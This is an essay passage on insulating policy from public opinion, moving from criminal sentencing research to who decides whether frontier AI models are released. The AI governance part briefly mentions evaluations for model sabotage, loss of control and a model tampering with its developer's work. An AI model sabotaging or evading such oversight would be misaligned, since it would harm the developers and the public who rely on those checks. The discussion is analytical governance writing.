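Delegating decisions about punishment can be legitimate, but there is much less reason to do it if the public is no harsher than the people who would decide in its place. Opinion polls make the public look harsh. In 1981 Gallup found that 64 per cent of people in England thought the courts' sentences were too short, and in an American survey from about the same time 83 per cent thought judges were not harsh enough. More recently, the research group More in Common put 45 per cent of Britons in a "punishment-first" group and 29 per cent in a group of "balancers".

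A poll asks about sentencing in general, though, and people who answer may be picturing the worst case they have read about. Diamond (1990), in *Revising Images of Public Punitiveness*, studied laypeople who pass real sentences. Most magistrates in England are unpaid volunteers without legal qualifications, who usually sit in panels of three. London also had paid professional magistrates who sat alone, and both groups handled a wide range of offenders. Diamond gave the same made-up cases to 36 lay magistrates and 16 professionals. She also used several months of observed hearings, including 910 cases before lay magistrates, and court records of 855 theft and burglary cases. She allowed for factors such as the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, and found no sign that the lay magistrates were more severe; if anything, they were more lenient.

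Research elsewhere has mostly also found lay judges more lenient than professionals. In one study in Poland, where lay and professional judges sat together, lay judges influenced the penalty in 85 per cent of cases that ended in a sentence, and they were the more lenient side in 70 per cent. In West Germany they had much less influence. Hungary seems to be an exception, perhaps because its lay judges tended to be older and more conservative. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, still describes English lay magistrates as the more lenient group, mainly because they think more about the individual offender and less about controlling crime.

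But lay magistrates are not a random sample of the public. They volunteer, they have had compulsory training since the 1960s, and Hans and colleagues quote a description of them in the late 1980s as white, middle-class and middle-aged. Diamond noticed that a newspaper attacking a lenient sentence would name the professional who passed it but would refer to a lay panel only as "magistrates". Lay magistrates were therefore in one way better insulated from public opinion than professionals, which may partly explain their leniency.

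"Harsher" can also mean more than one thing. *Alternative punishments*, which compares American laypeople with federal judges, reports that the two groups used prison in similar ways as crimes became more serious, but the laypeople imposed much larger fines and many more hours of community service. The laypeople were more severe overall, though they relied less on prison than the judges did.

### The Manchester weekend

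A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think if they knew more and had time to discuss it. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one, held in Manchester in April 1994 on the subject of crime. Interviewers questioned 869 people drawn at random from the electoral register, and 301 of them came for the weekend. They received a balanced booklet beforehand, talked in small groups, questioned experts and politicians from the three main parties, and then filled in the same questionnaire again. Those who came knew slightly more about law and politics than those who stayed at home, but the two groups were otherwise much alike.

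Answers to twelve of the sixteen questions about punishment changed significantly, all towards less punitive views. The table gives average answers to some of these questions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the strongest agreement.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Make sentences stiffer generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Give every murderer a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 |
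| Send fewer people to prison | 2.79 | 3.14 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Make life sentences mean life | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

According to The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions*, the share who thought prison an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. People also became more protective of suspects' rights, for instance the right to stay silent under police questioning. That matters for the argument, because protecting unpopular people is one of the things insulation is supposed to be for. But the participants were still fairly tough when they went home. A clear majority wanted to bring back the death penalty, as before. (The averages hide some movement, since only 58 per cent gave exactly the same answer on the death penalty both times.)

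The organisers think people changed their views because they learned things. The proportion who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose by more than 30 percentage points, and many participants seemed struck by how expensive prison was and by arguments that it might not work. But there was no control group, so part of the change could have come from simply taking part in the event. An earlier Canadian experiment provides stronger evidence that information affects people's views. Researchers randomly assigned people to read either a newspaper report of a sentence or detailed information from the court hearing of the same case, and those who read the newspaper report wanted more punishment.

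It is uncertain whether such changes last. Hough and Park (2002), in *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?*, confirm that opinion in Manchester moved on many measures but not all, and a later article that draws on their work reports that the change endured for many months. Indermaur, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *A matter of judgement*, used a randomly chosen control group and found that attitudes softened straight after people had received information and discussed it, but nine months later were no different from the control group's. They suggest that people had answered differently because they had a different task, not because they had been educated. If so, the Manchester results are weak evidence that governments could make the public more lenient by informing it, but still reasonable evidence of how people judge when given that task.

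More information about a case does not always make people less punitive, even briefly. *Information and punitiveness* describes an Irish television programme in which about 100 people heard a short summary of a real rape case and chose a sentence. Actors then performed parts of the hearing, including the victim's account of what the attack had done to her and the defendant's history of abuse, depression and remorse. The audience chose again, and the median sentence was ten years both times. When the audience learned that the real sentence was six years, with the last eighteen months suspended, 56 per cent called it much too lenient, and the share who thought judges did a poor job rose from 28 to 54 per cent. The programme was not a fair test of deliberation, because there was little time for discussion and another rape sentence had just caused an uproar in the press. Still, a fuller account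 of a violent crime adds detail about the violence as well as the offender's background.

Some criminologists distinguish public opinion, the answers people give to pollsters, from public judgement, the views they reach after learning about a question and debating it. The Manchester results suggest that the two can differ a good deal. A government that took the distinction seriously could hold deliberative polls regularly, perhaps before publishing plans for new laws or after a notorious crime. It would still have to decide whether to follow opinion or judgement, and most people vote on opinions they have not formed through such deliberation.

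Those opinions seem to affect how many people are imprisoned. In *Incarceration Nation* (2016), the political scientist Peter Enns argues that rising punitiveness among the American public was a major cause of the growth in imprisonment. He combined many survey questions into one measure and compared its changes with changes in crime and in the prison population. His conclusion conflicts with the view of critics such as Shammas that scholars exaggerate the influence of public opinion on punishment. But Enns also argues that people learn about crime from news that concentrates on violent cases and overrepresents non-white offenders. So although his work gives defenders of insulation a reason to worry about public opinion, their opponents can use it to argue that the news is to blame.

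### If the public turns out to be harsh

In *Must Penal Law Be Insulated from Public Influence?*, Berk (2021) argues against insulation. He says the evidence does not show that laypeople are systematically more punitive than experts, or less rational about punishment than about other things they vote on. The evidence on magistrates supports him on punitiveness, and the polls do not refute him, because they rarely put the same case to experts and the public. He also argues that moral panics and penal populism come from particular institutions, which a country could change, and not from public participation as such. A defender of insulation can accept that and reply that a policy buffer is one such change.

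Berk's last argument is that public anger at a wrong can be a moral judgement rather than a kind of sickness, so shutting it out may prolong an injustice. He draws on the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who argues that anger can be fitting even when it does the angry person no good. That seems right about many crimes. But we can know that anger is fitting without knowing how many years in prison it justifies, and penal policy consists largely of questions like that.

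Rappaport (2020), in *Some Doubts About "Democratizing" Criminal Justice*, criticises American legal scholars who want to return power to local people, for example through neighbourhood juries, and who expect this to make the system milder and fairer. He thinks they misjudge these communities, which may be less united and less independent than they suppose. He also says their belief that laypeople are mostly lenient and egalitarian runs "contrary to a wealth of social scientific evidence". The evidence from Manchester and the London courts does not support so strong a claim, at least for people who have a particular case to decide or a weekend to think about the issue.

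His better argument does not depend on who is right about this. The democratisers want both less imprisonment and more participation, and he asks which they would give up if participation produced harsher sentences. If they chose to keep participation, they would have to tell prisoners that self-government justified their longer terms. Giving it up would mean they had valued it only as a means to leniency, and that their priorities were much the same as those of the penal elitists they criticise. Someone who holds that punishment belongs to the public can consistently answer that the public is entitled to be harsh, within the limits of basic rights, but few reformers seem eager to say so. Defenders of insulation face a similar question if their board turns out to be severe.

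Bibas tries to avoid the problem by separating two levels of decision. Wholesale justice, in his terms, means making general policy, where sensational stories and stereotypes do the most harm. Retail justice means deciding what one offender deserves, which he thinks ordinary people do carefully and consistently. This distinction fits the evidence fairly well, since laypeople look most lenient when they have a defendant in front of them. It also lends some support to Lacey, whose proposal concerns policy. But Bibas wants the public to have a say in policy too, preferably in neighbourhoods, where people suffer from both the crime and the policing.

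Bibas also denies that insulation works. Relying on research by the legal scholar Rachel Barkow, he argues that the United States Sentencing Commission failed largely because it tried to be a secretive body of experts, so Congress began to disregard its recommendations when it showed independence. State commissions, he says, did better by working openly and including a wide range of people, some of them with political connections. But a policy made in private can last. Scotland still uses a system of children's hearings that, according to Garland, officials tried to keep away from the press and public consultation while they planned it, because they expected people to find it too radical. Bibas's evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that openness helps a commission survive than for the claim that insulation must fail. Lacey and Pettit could accept most of it, because they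 also want openness.

### Moral and instrumental measures

Garland does not take either side completely. He asks how to balance professional expertise against community sentiment, and he thinks the question is especially pressing where a measure rests on moral rather than instrumental considerations. A drug-treatment programme is mainly instrumental because its purpose is to reduce reoffending, and researchers can test whether it does. But when people demand a long sentence because a crime was wicked, they are making a moral judgment that no experiment could show to be mistaken. Experts have no special authority on that question, and the public has a much stronger claim to a say.

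The Manchester results partly fit this distinction. Participants changed their minds about whether prison reduces crime, which people can learn about, while support for the death penalty hardly moved. Garland gives the death penalty as an example of an attitude that persists despite new information. But support for giving every murderer a life sentence did fall, and that seems to be a moral question too. Many measures are both moral and instrumental. A life sentence keeps a dangerous person locked up and also marks how serious the crime was, and no one can set its length for one purpose without affecting the other.

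A division of labour also requires some agreement about who the experts are. Both camps rely on expertise but mean different kinds, although they are often said to disagree about whether to trust it. Judges and police officers know about punishment from their work, and criminologists from study. Many proposals for more democracy appeal to a third kind, the knowledge of people who have been in prison or been victims of crime. A former prisoner and a criminologist may both know a great deal about solitary confinement and still disagree about whether it is ever justified. A board made up mostly of prosecutors would probably write a different table of penalties from one made up mostly of former prisoners, so appointing the members is already a political decision about punishment.

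## Who decides today whether a frontier model is safe enough to release?

The company that builds a frontier model decides whether it is safe enough to release. It usually follows a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Governments have begun to build on these policies, mostly by asking companies to publish them, keep to them and let outsiders check.

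Two Anthropic releases show how the decision works in practice. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public.

### From testing to release

Testing starts while a model is still in training. Anthropic's staff examine copies saved at different points, as well as a version without safeguards, to see what the model can do when it refuses nothing. They run automated tests, and they run trials to measure how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. Outside experts also try to make it misbehave.

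Anthropic first had to decide whether to let its own staff use Mythos Preview widely, well before any customer had it. Early signs worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before allowing wide internal use of a model, in case the model damaged its systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. Staff then used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Anthropic's separate assessment of the risk that the model might tamper with the company's work. Employees carried out the 24-hour review, and Anthropic did not describe it publicly until April.

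Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations. They tested it for hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took their results into account but made the overall assessment itself.

Staff then compared the model with the company's capability thresholds. In the system card, Anthropic gives a judgement on each of four dangers.

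| Danger | Anthropic's judgement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident whether the model crosses the threshold; with strong safeguards, the risk is "very low but not negligible" |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Not crossed; the risk is low, with substantial uncertainty |
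| Sabotage by a model that has access to sensitive systems | The threshold applies; the risk is very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Speeding up AI research so much that two years of progress take one | Not crossed, but Anthropic is less confident of this than for any earlier model |

These comparisons depended partly on judgment. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Staff relied more on trends in performance and on the impressions of colleagues who used the model, which Anthropic calls inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. The company also admits it found oversights late in the process that might have led it to underestimate the model.

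After the specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment, the material goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, for the "ultimate determination". But this determination is fairly narrow, covering how the new model changes the analysis in the company's latest Risk Report, a regular publication on the dangers of all its models.

The most important decision about Mythos Preview, to restrict its release, depended on Anthropic's discretion and not on this procedure. None of the four thresholds concerns hacking as such, and Anthropic states in a footnote that its published policy did not require it to hold the model back. To explain the choice, the company writes only that "we decided" to release the model to a small number of partners, so that they could use it for defence. Most people would probably welcome the caution, but the policy would also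 have allowed a general release.

The last step is publication. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. It did so in the system card, its first for a model that the public could not buy. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, objects that the launch partners had received the model weeks earlier. The post argues that an accident there could have spread almost anywhere because those partners run so much of the internet's software. Whether Anthropic broke its rule depends on whether giving a model to partners counts as releasing it publicly. The policy does not define public release, so the company gets to interpret it. But the critic could object only because Anthropic had published the rule.

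In June Anthropic released the model in two versions. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not consider "safe for general use", and paying customers got Claude Fable 5, which had extra precautions that Anthropic warned were imperfect. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic published a lengthy system card but disclosed little about how it had built the models, including their size, design and training data. Anthropic had come to trust its safeguards since April and did not need anyone else's agreement to release the models.

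### Who can change the rules

The company also writes the rules it applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself voluntary, and its changelog lists five new versions between February and July 2026. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of updates. This helps them see the company's reasoning but doesn't let them veto a release.

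Some of the changes have been substantial. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The third version, adopted in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. It reasons that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but it also means that the danger Anthropic will accept depends partly on what its competitors do, which gives the public even less control over the level of risk.

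OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they chose, then made the final decision and could accept any remaining risk, though the board could reverse that decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, relied more on committees. When a model reached a warning level, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response. The three companies gave the final decision to different people, but all of them were within the company or on its board, and no outsider had to approve changes or exceptions to the thresholds.

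*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve such policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores do not simply reflect criteria that no AI company meets.

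The researchers assessed whether each company stated an explicit risk threshold and whether it had consulted the public or regulators in setting one. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its tolerance for risk. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" about drastic steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive role like that of the Responsible Scaling Officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

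These scores measure documents, and a company may behave more or less carefully than its policy suggests. The researchers also judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their study came out before the third version of Anthropic's policy, so the 34 per cent score does not describe the policy that applied to Mythos Preview. But the findings do support the more limited conclusion that outsiders who read these frameworks in 2025 could not reliably predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

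### Washington's voluntary system

In the United States, an order that President Biden signed in 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026), but President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. The government has since returned to testing by agreement. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

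An executive order in June led to a broader framework. The consultant Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold for doing so is classified. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the largest developers discussed the rules with officials at the White House in August. This arrangement gives the state more information about dangerous models, which may well make releases safer, but it does much less for the public. Without knowing the threshold, people cannot debate whether it is too high or tell whether a particular model should have gone to the government.

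The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more open, partly because it is only one page long. President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September, and Trump called it "morally binding". They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord as an instruction to the companies to police themselves, with room left for future laws. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said the same day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

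The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

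Audits could reduce the companies' control over the evidence, even if the companies still decided what to release. An auditor who could inspect the tests and publish a critical report would give the public another source for facts that now come mostly from the developer. But the benefit depends on what the auditor may see, who receives the report, and what standard the auditor applies. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and those standards will be internal. An auditor who checks only whether a company has met its own standards won't assess whether they accept too much risk.

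Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board would be the nearest American equivalent to a sentencing commission if it could block a release, but it would not change who decides if it only gave advice.

### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a more permanent body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that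 nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

The new authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison makes the authority sound more official than it would be. FINRA works under federal law, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. The AI companies plan to operate without government oversight, at least at first. Their own body would also certify the auditors who inspect them.

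The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, so it would be unfair to conclude that they set out to avoid supervision. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Anthropic's policy goes further, stating that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. Anthropic still makes the final decision about its own models, but at least on paper it believes somebody else should, unlike the English guardians, who believed that penal policy was safer in their own hands.

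Self-regulation has some support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading companies as in many ways a positive step, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Industry standards can also change faster than statutes, which is an advantage when a company revises its safety policy five times in six months. But faster revision helps the public only if it improves the standards, and under self-regulation the companies would also judge whether it does.

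### What the law requires

European law goes furthest. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance in some other way. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

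Companies do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so this is not a licensing system. Under the code, they also propose their own criteria for acceptable risk. Unlike in the American system, however, officials with legal powers can read those criteria, challenge them and act if a company's answer is unsatisfactory.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable but leaves its content largely to the company. This may encourage vagueness, since a developer that promises to pause at a precise threshold is easier to fine than one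 that promises to consider pausing where appropriate.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. According to GovAI, both laws, like the European one, grew partly out of the companies' own frameworks. This gave legislators a workable starting point, but the companies had chosen the basic method, with its thresholds and matching safeguards, before any legislature considered it.

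California legislators have defined a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic uses similar figures in its compliance documents, but its voluntary policy reserves "catastrophic" for still worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. The legal definition establishes which harms a company must address, but a risk threshold also needs a probability, and the definition doesn't specify how likely such a harm may be before the company has to stop.

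The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed, or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

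### Which form of insulation is it?

The arrangements differ in who has the last word on a release, and in why the public does not.

| Arrangement | Last word on release | Main form of insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety frameworks | The company | Default, with some information withheld |
| US government testing | The company | Default, with a classified threshold |
| White House Accord | The company | Default |
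| Standards Authority (planned) | Probably the company | Default |
| California and New York laws | The company, with duties to publish and report | Default, with less information withheld |
| EU AI Act | The company at first, but the Commission can restrict the model | Delegation |

Only the European arrangement closely resembles a sentencing commission. Elected governments and an elected parliament gave the European Commission its powers for a stated purpose, and they can amend the Act. The state laws are harder to classify. A legislature has required the companies to write rules and follow them, which partly recognizes the companies' role, but it has not limited the risk they may impose. A grant of power without such a limit is at best a weak form of delegation.

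"Default" also needs qualifying in the American case, because elected politicians have been involved. The President negotiated the Accord himself and signed it publicly. In England the guardians kept politicians at a distance from penal policy for decades, whereas politicians in Washington have taken part and chosen to leave the decision with the companies. Voters can hold the President and Congress responsible for that choice, but they have no such power over the executive who approves a model's release.

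Outsiders can take part in some of the work. In June an accredited American standards committee began drafting a framework for managing frontier risks, and ANSI invited civil society to take part alongside industry, government and universities (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Anyone can also read the companies' published policies and system cards and argue about them in public, as the critic on LessWrong did. A standards committee works by consensus, so a civil-society group with a seat could have real influence over the wording. The group would still need to know the committee exists, understand the subject and have staff with time for meetings, and even then nobody on the committee can stop a release.

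## How much of a safety threshold is a technical question?

The most common reason for leaving release decisions to AI developers and their advisers is that few other people understand the models. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out this case before arguing for more public participation. On this view, scientists learn by testing rather than voting, and the public hears many exaggerated fears and hopes about AI. The article's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' knowledge had to override public opinion about lockdowns.

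The example supports less than it seems to. Epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but their training didn't equip them to judge how much lost schooling was worth accepting to prevent those deaths. In most democracies, elected governments made that choice. Ter-Minassian similarly replies that many important decisions about AI concern social effects that anyone can understand, so the technical barriers are lower than people assume. But a safety threshold might be an exception, because it looks like the most technical decision of all.

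### The parts of a threshold

Suppose a developer wants to limit the risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has to answer five questions to state the limit fully.

| Part | Question | What evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model guide a novice through the work? | Most of it |
| Likelihood | How probable is it that someone uses this help and kills people? | Some of it, with wide uncertainty |
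| Harms that count | Only deaths, or also injuries, panic and economic loss? | How large each harm would be, but not whether to count it |
| Acceptable risk | What chance of those harms is worth taking for the benefits? | The likely benefits, but not how to weigh them against the harms |
| Distribution | Who runs the risk, and who gets the benefits? | Who these people are, but not whether the arrangement is fair |

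Experts have the strongest claim to decide questions about what a model can do. It takes a microbiologist to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, and a public vote would not improve the answer.

Likelihood is harder to estimate, because a capable model causes deaths only if someone wants to misuse it, gets past the safeguards and then succeeds in the laboratory. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that companies know their models while governments have the intelligence about who might attack and how well society could cope. So even if estimating likelihood is a purely technical question, a developer's staff have only part of the expertise needed.

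Evidence matters to the other three parts too, but it can't settle them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, for example, changed which harms it counted. Its November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. A later version, revised after a workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, added harms such as large-scale discrimination. Some of the reasons were factual, since slow, cumulative damage had come to seem more probable. But no test could determine whether discrimination belongs on the same list as a biological weapon.

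Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite an example about how harm is distributed from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each. Someone who cares mainly about what happens to each individual will think the single long disability is worse, while someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent. The two could therefore want different safety limits even if they agreed on every fact.

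### Five developers and a thousand deaths

A hypothetical example shows where the value judgements enter. Suppose a regulator allows each of five developers a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is about 1 in 2,000 a year, and about 0.5 per cent over ten years. The expected toll is the probability times the number of deaths, or 0.1 deaths per developer per year.

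Anyone who accepts the starting numbers has to accept these results, but the results do not establish whether the limit is a good one. Regulators in other industries do not agree on a limit either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, so the invented limit would be too high. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, even 1 in a billion is unacceptable. Differences between the activities may explain part of the gap, but better arithmetic seems unlikely to close it.

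Now suppose the event would kill a million people. To keep the expected toll at 0.1 deaths a year, the regulator would have to lower each developer's limit to 1 in 10 million. Keeping the expected toll constant is itself a value judgement, because it treats a million deaths in one disaster as exactly a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths. Many people would want a stricter limit, since a disaster on this scale could also destroy the institutions that survivors depend on. Others might object that the money spent on such a remote danger could save more lives elsewhere. A mathematician can calculate the limit each view implies but cannot determine which view to hold.

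The regulator also has to decide whether to limit the risk from each developer or from the whole industry. If the public will accept a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, an equal split allows each of the five developers only 1 in 50,000. If a sixth arrives, either every developer's limit must be tightened or the newcomer must stay out. American regulators faced a simpler version of this choice with rocket launches. They first set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

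Borrowing a safety threshold from another industry can change its meaning. Many regulators accept a 1 in a million yearly risk of death for any one person, which is probably strict for people who live near a chemical plant. For a product that could endanger all eight billion people, the same limit would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year.

Many developers avoid stating a total. They ask how much danger a new model adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that the baseline moves, so the total can rise without anyone noticing. If each release may add 10 per cent to the risk of the one before (another invented figure), ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, though each increase looks small. The choice of baseline, which looks like a detail of method, can determine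 how much danger the public lives with.

### How much evidence is enough?

The argument from inductive risk challenges even the experts' claim to judge capability and likelihood. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

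Heather Douglas, another philosopher, revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research, such as interpreting ambiguous data. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who worries more about missing a dangerous chemical than about banning a harmless one has a reason to count the doubtful slides as cancerous.

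Something similar could easily happen near a capability threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer will add strict safeguards if a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by 15 percentage points. It recruits 80 volunteers and gives half the model and the other half only the internet. Of the 40 volunteers with the model, 12 succeed, compared with 7 of the 40 without it. The rise is 12.5 points, just under the threshold. But with so few volunteers, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the result) runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 31.

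The evidence doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. The developer can therefore release it without added safeguards if the rule is to add them only when a model is shown to be over the threshold, but not if the rule is to add them unless a model is shown to be under it. A larger trial would help, but if the true rise is 12.5 points, the developer would need more than 2,000 volunteers in each group to expect an interval wholly below 15. Someone would then have to decide whether the extra certainty was worth the cost and delay. Koessler and colleagues recognise the same trade-off when they ask how many false alarms to accept for each missed danger.

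In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let somebody else decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the evidence for it is good enough. He seems right, but much less depends on accepting a probability than on accepting a hypothesis. When a developer announces only "threshold not crossed", it has applied a standard on behalf of its readers, who could apply their own if it published the interval from 6 points down to 31 points up.

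A more practical reply is to make the value choices in advance and hand the rest to experts. Criminal courts already work like this. The law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and jurors apply that standard without having to invent it. A legislature could likewise require developers to treat a model as dangerous unless they are 95 per cent confident that it is below the threshold, and statisticians could then design the trials. Deciding early has another advantage, according to Koessler and colleagues, because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results has every incentive to find them acceptable. (It may still be tempted to produce a low estimate.)

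This reply answers most of the challenge, but somebody must choose the standard, and for most frontier models that is still the developer. Such a standard also works badly for evidence that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's staff could not have used a rule about confidence intervals to decide how much weight to give their colleagues' impressions of Claude Mythos Preview. Some value judgements will therefore remain with the people who run the tests, as they do with pathologists, and it would be absurd to hold a public debate about each one. Asking experts to say which calls were close and which way they leaned is more reasonable.

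### Sizewell B

Nuclear engineers once kept decisions about acceptable risk largely to themselves. In Britain this began to change after a long public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the national safety regulator publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, he also noticed that the electricity board's safety criteria differed from those of the government's inspectors.

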